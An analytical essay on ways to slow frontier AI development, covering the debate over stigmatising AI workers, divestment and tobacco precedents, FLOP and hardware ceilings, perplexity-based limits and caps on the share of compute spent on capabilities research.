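Miller said that speaking plainly about risk was not enough and that people should call those who build such systems evil. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities objected that taking a job at an AI company requires less failure of character than taking one at a tobacco company, even though AI could do far more harm. He thought most of his colleagues were either principled people or fairly ordinary ones who tell themselves a vague story about doing good.

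Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superhuman AI could kill 8 billion. He thought AI workers felt morally superior only because society had stigmatised tobacco for decades but had not yet begun to stigmatise them. The employee replied that someone who shared Miller's beliefs and took the job anyway would be worse than a tobacco worker, but most AI workers don't share them. Another participant said ignorance does not remove responsibility, since someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud still owes its victims something.

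The two men were partly answering different questions, one about harm and one about character. How the harms compare depends on the probability that frontier AI kills everyone. If it were 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths would equal one year of deaths from tobacco, and at higher probabilities AI would be much worse. Comparing character means looking at what a worker believes and how carefully he has checked. The Anthropic employee put the chance that his work was a terrible mistake at around 25 percent, so he can't plead ignorance, though he can say that he expects the work to reduce risk on balance.

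Others in the discussion wanted to condemn the work but not the person, because a researcher who hears that his work is evil can still change his mind, whereas calling him evil mostly ends the conversation. Miller thought a decade of friendly conversation had failed and that very high pay was leading people to ignore their consciences, but he wanted to offer a way back to those who left and spoke out. Soares thought the question of whether AI workers are evil distracted from his post.

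After part of the discussion turned to a Nazi war criminal, an alignment researcher at OpenAI said that comparisons to such figures made him less willing to talk to the people who made them. One person's reaction proves little, and he had an interest in the outcome, but this is some direct evidence of how such language works, because he was the sort of person the stigma was supposed to influence.

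In the later discussion of Miller's speech on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, favoured stigma for people who work on frontier development, but not for everyone associated with AI. He wanted to exempt developers of self-driving cars and people trying to stop dangerous AI. Miller largely agreed. The narrower rule is easier to defend, and it leaves engineers other AI work they can move to without stigma. It leaves open how to treat a safety researcher at a frontier company, whose work may make the next model easier to release.

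They also disagreed about timing. One participant argued that calling meat-eaters murderers might work where 90 percent of people are vegetarian but backfires where 1 percent are, because onlookers have to decide who is the villain and most will side with the majority. He also cited a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12 percent disagreed. Miller took such polls to mean that opponents of the race were already the majority and only needed to realize it. That inference seems too quick, because a person can want more attention to a risk without disapproving of a neighbour who works at Google.

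### Why safety advocates did not treat AI companies like oil companies

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander explained why AI developers did not already face this kind of stigma. He imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community" and their staff went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was like that, partly because people worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

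His main argument against a campaign of shame was that it would most hurt the companies most capable of feeling shame. If they slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and stressed that he had made up the dates. Safety advocates could also lose the companies' funding for good safety research, access to their latest models and willingness to listen to proposals for common rules. A fight might also turn AI researchers in general against safety, much as Texas oilmen are against environmentalists.

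By 2026 the alliance between safety advocates and AI companies was less valuable. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and some safety advocates were publicly attacking Dario Amodei for encouraging a race with China. The companies were raising tens of billions of dollars from ordinary investors, so they depended much less on the goodwill of the people who had helped to start them. But advocates still had some access that they could lose, such as METR's place inside Anthropic.

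Alexander's worry about who would take the lead has become more serious. His hypothetical gaps were four years long, but Epoch AI measured a lead of about four months over freely downloadable models. Shaming one careful company into slowing down would therefore gain very little time. The November 2026 US restrictions on Chinese access to chips may lengthen the gap with China, but not with Meta or SpaceXAI.

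The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves called for a slower pace in September 2026. Critics can now hold them to those statements, which is easier than persuading the public of a new moral principle.

### What earlier stigmas achieved

Divestment campaigns ask universities and pension funds to sell their shares in certain industries, most famously fossil fuels. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) modelled how such selling affects "dirty" companies. When ethical investors sell, the share price has to fall far enough to attract other buyers. The company must then offer a higher return to raise new money, so fewer of its projects are worth doing.

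The size of this effect depends on how much money ethical investors hold, how many companies they avoid and how easily other investors can replace other shares with the avoided ones. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that ethical investors hold under 2 percent of American stock market wealth and that the targeted companies make up about a quarter of all firms. Shares in clean and dirty companies move so closely together that other investors need hardly any discount to hold more of the dirty ones, so the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices barely moved when companies joined or left a leading ethical index.

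Other estimates are higher. Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* gives 8 basis points if one accepts a trade group's much larger count of ethical investment. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a study linking lower environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores to expected returns that are 13 basis points higher per month. The next table applies all three figures to $65 billion, the size of the funding round Anthropic completed in 2026.

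| Basis of the estimate | Rise in the yearly cost of capital | Extra yearly cost on $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Divestment at current levels | 0.44 basis points | $2.9 million |
| Divestment with the trade group's count | 8 basis points | $52 million |
| ESG score lower by one standard deviation | About 156 basis points | About $1 billion |

The last figure probably reflects more than disapproval, since investors also want higher returns from companies that may face lawsuits or new laws. A stigma could make both more likely for AI developers, and may affect them more this way than through divestment. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement Better Than Divestment for Dirty Companies*, investors holding over 80 percent of all investable wealth would have to divest to raise the cost of capital by more than 1 percent.

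Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares and voting instead of divesting. That would be difficult at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. Divestment campaigners often say they mainly want to weaken an industry's political support, and these estimates don't measure that effect.

Tobacco shows what a stigma can do over a longer period. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12 percent in 2022. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws caused much of the decline, and they also made smoking less respectable. Schneider and colleagues note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International warned in 2015 that their image made recruitment difficult. Yet the industry survived, and the decline in smoking took more than half a century. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a stigma on frontier AI would have to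 work much faster.

When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him within days. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists almost universally disapproved of editing embryos to make babies, many countries already banned it, and few people stood to make money from breaking the bans. None of these conditions holds for frontier AI. Even the stigma on embryo editing may be weakening, as several start-ups raised money in 2025 to research it.

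Nuclear power is a mixed case, because public opposition held the industry back for decades in some countries without stopping it worldwide. People mostly objected to the plants and seldom shunned the engineers. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, a period that included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Public opposition contributed, but so did rising costs and slow growth in electricity demand. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power and China built many new plants.

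### Who leaves and who gains

Employees who care most about harm respond most strongly to being told that they are causing it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would refuse to cut corners on safety. If 100 researchers leave because of stigma, and 80 of them are from the careful group, the share of careful researchers falls from 20 percent to 13 percent. If the developer can replace the 100, it will work just as fast as before but less safely.

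Schneider and colleagues found sorting of this kind in both of their laboratory experiments. In one, they fixed the number of jobs, so that refusing work prevented no harm, and let workers reduce the harm at their own expense. Someone who cared only about results should have wanted the job, but participants who had behaved more honestly in an earlier game still avoided it. This suggests that people refuse harmful work partly to avoid being involved in it, even when they could do some good by taking it.

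In the same experiment, workers in the harmful jobs unexpectedly paid to reduce the harm more often than workers in the beneficial jobs paid to increase the benefit. The researchers suspect that the higher wages in the harmful jobs made those workers more generous. The finding is a reason not to assume that everyone who stays is unscrupulous, though a student paying a few francs faces a very different decision from an engineer considering whether to delay a product.

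Losing careful staff may still be worthwhile if they are hard to replace or if they use their freedom to inform the public. Losing them does the most harm at the developer with the best safety practices, because careful people tend to work there.

Until stigma spreads worldwide, American disapproval will mainly restrain American developers and have little effect on engineers in China. Asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vice President J.D. Vance wondered whether China would pause too, according to a note in Soares's post. Miller hopes that a worldwide stigma would make a treaty possible, and shared disgust at a weapon has helped with treaties before.

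### Resignations, recruitment and data centres in 2026

Several employees left AI companies in public protest early in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. Their objections differed, and none of them left over the size of a training run. Sharma's departure fits the worry about losing conscientious staff, since his job was to make Anthropic's models safer.

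The Pentagon agreement also led many customers to delete ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. This hurt OpenAI, but it moved customers from one frontier developer to another. Consumers who want less frontier training would have to leave all the leading developers, and most find it hard to give up Google or Microsoft.

There is less direct evidence on recruitment. Frontier developers pay some researchers millions of dollars a year, but a shortage of skilled people explains that better than moral discomfort does. Investors gave few signs of reluctance, as the sums Anthropic and SpaceX raised in 2026 show.

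Opposition to data centres has had more visible results. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 American projects that companies cancelled in 2025 after local protests. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Developers responded to those complaints with measures such as the electricity pledges of early 2026, which did not commit anyone to use less compute. A company can pay to resolve such complaints and then build, but it could not do so as easily if neighbours objected to the training itself.

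One advantage of blocking a data centre over shaming a single buyer is that it causes less leakage. When a town refuses a site, everyone has less capacity until a company finds another site with enough power, which in 2026 could take years.

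## Limits on the size of a training run or a cluster

Several researchers have proposed numerical limits on computing power that would apply to every developer. Some proposals would cap the total FLOP used to train a model, and others would cap the hardware a developer may use. Both kinds would prohibit developers from exceeding the limit, whereas the thresholds in EU and Californian law only trigger duties such as reporting.

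### What each kind of ceiling stops

Under a FLOP ceiling, a developer may start a training run only if the estimated number of floating-point operations it will use is below the ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors this over a limit based on tests of a model's capabilities, because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

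A FLOP ceiling needs a definition of a training run, or a developer could stop just below the limit, then resume training and call the rest a new run. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds the compute for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, to the compute for the original model. In distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the training of both counts. Trial models that people examine and discard do not count, which is a large exemption because developers already spend most of their R&D compute outside final training runs.

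A hardware ceiling limits the number of chips or their combined speed in FLOP/s. It doesn't limit the total FLOP used in a training run, because even a small cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough. But a ten-year run is of little use to a developer whose rivals release new models every few months.

With a FLOP ceiling on its own, a company with a million chips could train one model after another just below the limit, or run huge numbers of copies of a finished model. A hardware ceiling would restrict both, along with experiments, but it would also make it harder to serve customers.

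### Published thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Two of these four were mentioned above. The others are *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft of an agreement to be led by the United States and China. In the table below, "controlled" means that the activity needs a licence or must be monitored.

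| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training controlled above | Hardware forbidden above | Hardware controlled above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |
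| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |

Post-training is training after pre-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues would require any site with more than 16 H100 chips to be a monitored facility. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running an AI system, not to training it.

The strict FLOP ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000. The lowest is about 1/24 of the earlier estimate for GPT-4, so it would forbid repeating that run. The highest, 10^27 FLOP, is only twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest runs have continued to grow fivefold a year, one may have passed the highest ceiling around the end of 2025, though no developer has confirmed it.

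### How long a cluster takes to reach a ceiling

Rearranging the formula for the size of a training run gives the time a cluster needs:

seconds = ceiling in FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

For 10,000 H100s at 35 percent utilisation and a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, this is

10^25 / (10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about nine years. The following table gives the times for other clusters at the same utilisation.

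| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 57 years | 5,700 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 33 days | 11 months | 92 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| 220,000 H100s | 4 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |

The last row is roughly the size of Colossus 1, if each of its chips were as fast as an H100.

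*A Narrow Path* sets a much stricter limit on clusters than on training runs. A cluster of the maximum permitted size would produce about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the limit of 10^27 FLOP on training runs would rarely matter. Under the MIRI draft, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in about three weeks, but reaching the forbidden level would take years.

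These times assume that all the chips are in one well-connected cluster. A developer could try to evade a hardware ceiling by linking several smaller clusters over the internet. Slow connections leave chips waiting for data, but researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. The times also depend on numerical precision. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a ceiling has to specify how to count operations of different precision.

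### How low the ceiling should be

Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the model is dangerous. Many capable models are already close to the proposed ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Methods would also improve between the drafting of an agreement and its entry into force, so developers could by then train better models below the ceiling.

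Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a stricter hardware limit. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people make slower progress on interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, everyone dies. They therefore see no point in working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be.

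This is a reasonable argument for a limit on unmonitored chips, because few individuals own nine H100s. It is a weaker argument for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on all training, which would stop every frontier developer from building new general models, including ones that might help with medical research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The argument could also justify a limit of one chip as easily as eight, unless someone can show how much risk each level adds.

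A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would block only training runs much larger than recent ones, which may make it easier to adopt. In Aguirre's example, the US government begins by asking companies that are based in the US, do business there or use American chips to halt any run that might exceed the ceiling. Developers operating in the US would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, so the authorities would still know about significant projects below the ceiling.

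Higher ceilings are also easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but would need most of a century to reach 10^27. However, a ceiling high enough to be out of reach of small hidden clusters may also permit a dangerous model.

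### Whether ceilings slow the discovery of better algorithms

A ceiling would last longer if it also slowed research into algorithms that need less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses past research to test whether it would. The paper lists 36 pre-training innovations from Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier versions they built on. Both models were among the best openly available when they came out, and their developers had described their training in detail.

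For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough detail. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under caps of various sizes. The FLOP caps he considered would give each researcher or company a budget, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. Such a budget is stricter than a cap of the same size on each run, because one paper may report many runs.

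The 36 innovations varied enormously in the computing power they required. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. Its eight chips together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of one H100. By contrast, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took negligible FLOP but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 used negligible FLOP. Several of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can test without training a whole model. A FLOP cap would not have prevented any of the nine, though a hardware cap might have prevented some.

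A hardware cap of eight H100s, the number Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Caps might have more effect in the future. Among innovations that needed more than negligible FLOP, the FLOP used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed rose about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels could then slow research, but they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

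Barnett's study leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that an innovation still helps in large models, so the innovations took more compute to develop than the study counts. But the researchers had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner. The dataset also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

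Ruling out half the innovations would not necessarily halve the rate of progress, because some innovations matter far more than others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. The transformer could have been developed even under the eight-H100 cap. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to restrict research as well as compute, so his conclusion suits his employer's position. But most of his figures come from published papers, so others can check them.

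### How a fixed ceiling weakens

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate that both Barnett and Scher and colleagues use. This is slightly faster than the doubling in efficiency every nine months assumed earlier. At the threefold rate, a fixed ceiling of F FLOP allows, after t years, what would have taken

F × 3^t

Suppose governments had set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs in 2025. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, developers could legally match Grok 4 after ln(500)/ln(3), or 5.7 years. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, they would need only 3.6 years. A single breakthrough like the transformer would shorten either period by almost two years.

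Reinforcement learning creates another gap. If the ceiling counts only pre-training, it doesn't stop a developer from using post-training to improve a model it trained before the ceiling existed. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, about 2 percent of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, however few FLOP it takes.

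A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute each time it runs. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and many copies of a model can work on one problem at once. None of this compute adds to the training total. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that such methods were undermining laws based on training compute, at a time when pre-training seemed to be producing smaller gains. He recommended that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms.

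Hardware ceilings cover inference, which is one reason to combine them with FLOP ceilings. But controlling how people use existing models is more intrusive than controlling the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before anyone has built a model that is dangerous simply to run.

Another response is to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it, guided by a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched an older one's scores with a third of the compute, for instance, the panel might cut the ceiling from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The proposal includes a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

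Limits on hardware would also have to fall. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to 0.6 of one H100 after three years to provide the same protection. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor all of them and think it would be wrong to try.

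For this reason, their draft would also ban research that makes frontier models more capable or the agreement harder to verify. It would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Developers could still carry out monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but only with approved methods. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". A ban would also be hard to enforce, since Barnett's data show that some important discoveries need almost no hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that it is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Without some restriction on research, a low ceiling would probably provide a delay of years rather than decades.

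A fixed ceiling also creates the compute overhang described earlier if companies keep buying chips. A schedule that raised the ceiling slightly every day would release the extra capacity gradually, and a panel could still lower the ceiling if someone found a much more efficient method.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting what pre-training produces instead of what goes into it. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Perplexity is

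exp(−(1/N) × [ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N])

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss L in the scaling law described earlier. For a perplexity of 2 it is 0.69.

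The values in the table come from Pachocki's OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The third column converts them into the average (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
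| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. They would also agree in advance on what they have to achieve before they can set the next limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither a figure for the first limit nor a date.

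He worries mainly that AI systems will soon help invent better pre-training methods. He thinks this could bring a rush of advances as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. A FLOP ceiling would do little about such advances, because they would let developers train better models with the same compute. A perplexity limit would still apply, since the score improves whether the gain comes from more chips or better algorithms. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity called it "directionally much better than just compute", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

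A perplexity limit would also be practical to apply during training. Developers measure the loss throughout a run, so they could stop when it reached the limit. Scaling laws would usually let them predict before a run whether it would reach the limit.

Pachocki admits that perplexity does not account for advances outside pre-training, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which is a serious gap. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable through reinforcement learning and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The score has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so pre-training had not reached its end, although Caputo was right that developers had found other ways to make models more capable.

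Perplexity also doesn't measure performance on any task people care about. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Anyone who set a perplexity limit would therefore be guessing how dangerous the models just past it might be, as would anyone who set a FLOP ceiling.

Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, the constant E in the scaling law. As models approach it, their scores will improve more slowly, and each small improvement may represent a larger gain in ability. Successive limits might then have to be set closer and closer together.

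Pachocki's remaining concern is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because developers train and test on different data. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code, which would be a poor test of a model trained mainly on ordinary prose. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another has 1.0 per token with tokens that average five. The second looks worse, but both have a log-perplexity of 0.2 per byte, so they predict the text equally well.

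Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other developers might need to report scores per byte and use a different test set.

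A binding limit would also change developers' incentives, because a developer that now wants the best score it can get might benefit from a worse one. It could train its model on less text of the kind used in the test, so that the model scored worse than its general ability warranted. Independent testers could make this harder by choosing varied texts and keeping them secret.

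## Limits on the share of compute spent on making models more capable

Under a capabilities-share limit, a developer moves chips from capabilities work to serving customers or supporting safety research. None of these chips go to rivals, so the limit avoids most of the leakage that weakens a cut in chip purchases, where rivals can buy the chips the developer gives up.

### Minimum shares for safety research

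Early proposals set a minimum share of compute for safety instead of a maximum for capabilities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the compute it then had to superintelligence alignment, which is research on ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for this work, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never delivered the promised amount of compute.

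The pledge was also smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured, not what it would buy later. If a developer's total compute triples every year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to less than 7 percent after one year and about 0.25 percent after four.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on making AI safe and its use ethical, as the economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Because the target is a share of the budget, the amount grows with the company. If a developer uses 66 percent of its compute for R&D, a third of that would be 22 percent of its total compute. But budgets also cover salaries, so a developer could meet the target by hiring people for this work and still give them too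 few chips.

A more recent proposal ties the minimum to how capable models are. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for a quarter of compute to go to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. The share would rise after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ptd treats as the strongest public model, scores 169.

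The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The score of 205 comes from a comparison of damage. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that of the 2026 Binance hack, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. Five ECI points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models can complete, and ptd assumes that they also double the danger. Starting from $4.5 billion, the middle of the range, AI would reach the scale of Chernobyl after a further

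log₂(700/4.5) × 5 ≈ 36 points,

which gives 205.

ptd admits that the assumption about danger is heavily simplified, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If danger doubled every three points, the trigger would be about 191, and if it doubled every ten, about 242. The difference matters because the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work to arrive at about 210. The trigger might therefore come long after the point at which the safety work was needed. The cost of a reactor's safety systems is also a poor guide to how much research an unsolved problem requires.

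ptd concedes that 25 percent "seems like a bad joke" beside plans that would hold research to less than 20 percent of compute. The argument for it is that companies might accept it, and that a modest commitment with a definite trigger would set a precedent for stricter ones. Gan's results are a reason to start sooner, though. In his model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so compute spent on safety early protects more than the same share spent late.

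A minimum share of compute for safety does not limit capabilities research. Gan's standard example is a developer that spends 50 percent of its compute on capabilities, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on serving customers. It could raise the safety share to 25 percent by cutting the customer share to 25 percent, without delaying its next model.

### A maximum share for capabilities research

A government can limit the share of compute spent on capabilities by setting minimum shares for other uses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the American government require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities. Requiring them to use all of their compute to serve customers would amount to a pause.

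Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a simpler, direct limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the same organisation's blog. They illustrate its effect with a developer whose compute is divided as follows.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
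| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which the share of compute spent on capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, which includes the customer use that feeds training. The figures are invented, but the starting point resembles Anthropic's reported split for the first half of 2026. In the example, the other active uses grow roughly in proportion to their size, so customers gain far more compute than safety researchers do.

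Such a limit requires trustworthy accounts of how developers use their compute. Larsen and Dean would start with verified compute allocation disclosures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers these disclosures necessary for nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research.

### How long a 15 percent cap would delay AI

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems can do AI research themselves. The simple delay formula gives almost the same answer. At fivefold growth a year, cutting capabilities compute from 66 to 15 percent causes a delay of

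ln(66/15) / ln(5) = 0.92 years,

or about eleven months. The cut to 20 percent in the illustration would give about nine months. If compute grew only threefold a year, the 15 percent cap would cause a delay of 16 months.

If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate despite the cap, the eleven months would shrink to seven. Such steady progress is less likely here than under a limit on training runs, because a cap on the capabilities share also covers the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms. Some of this research would still continue, since nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study needed almost no compute.

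The simple formula leaves out the feedback that defines an intelligence explosion, where better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. The AI Futures Project simulates this feedback in its AI Futures Model. In the model, AI systems take over coding and later the choice of experiments, while the compute available for experiments limits how much research can speed up. The researchers set many of the model's parameters by judgement.

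Gan's model has the same kind of feedback and is simple enough to work through by hand. In it, the pace of capabilities research is

pace = p × (x × K)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute and x is the share that goes to capabilities. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute, and p measures how productive the current model is as a researcher. Gan sets ε at one half, so a developer that cuts its capabilities compute to a quarter works half as fast. He also assumes that total compute doubles every six months.

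The value of p rises as models improve, but it depends only on the capability already reached. It therefore cancels out when one compares how long a developer takes to reach the same capability with two different shares. If a developer using 66 percent would need T months, then at 15 percent it needs t months, where

√(15/66) × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 2^(T/12) − 1

Each side is the amount of research the developer has accumulated, leaving out the effect of p.

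Gan considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this period lasts 18 months. With T = 18, the equation gives t = 27.3, so a 15 percent cap that begins with the period delays its end by about nine months. If the cap begins a year earlier, T is 30 and the delay is about eleven months. For longer periods the delay approaches 12.8 months, the same figure the simple formula gives for compute that doubles every six months. An estimate of about a year is therefore reasonable for a cap that starts early, provided compute keeps growing at about its recent rate and developers obey the cap.

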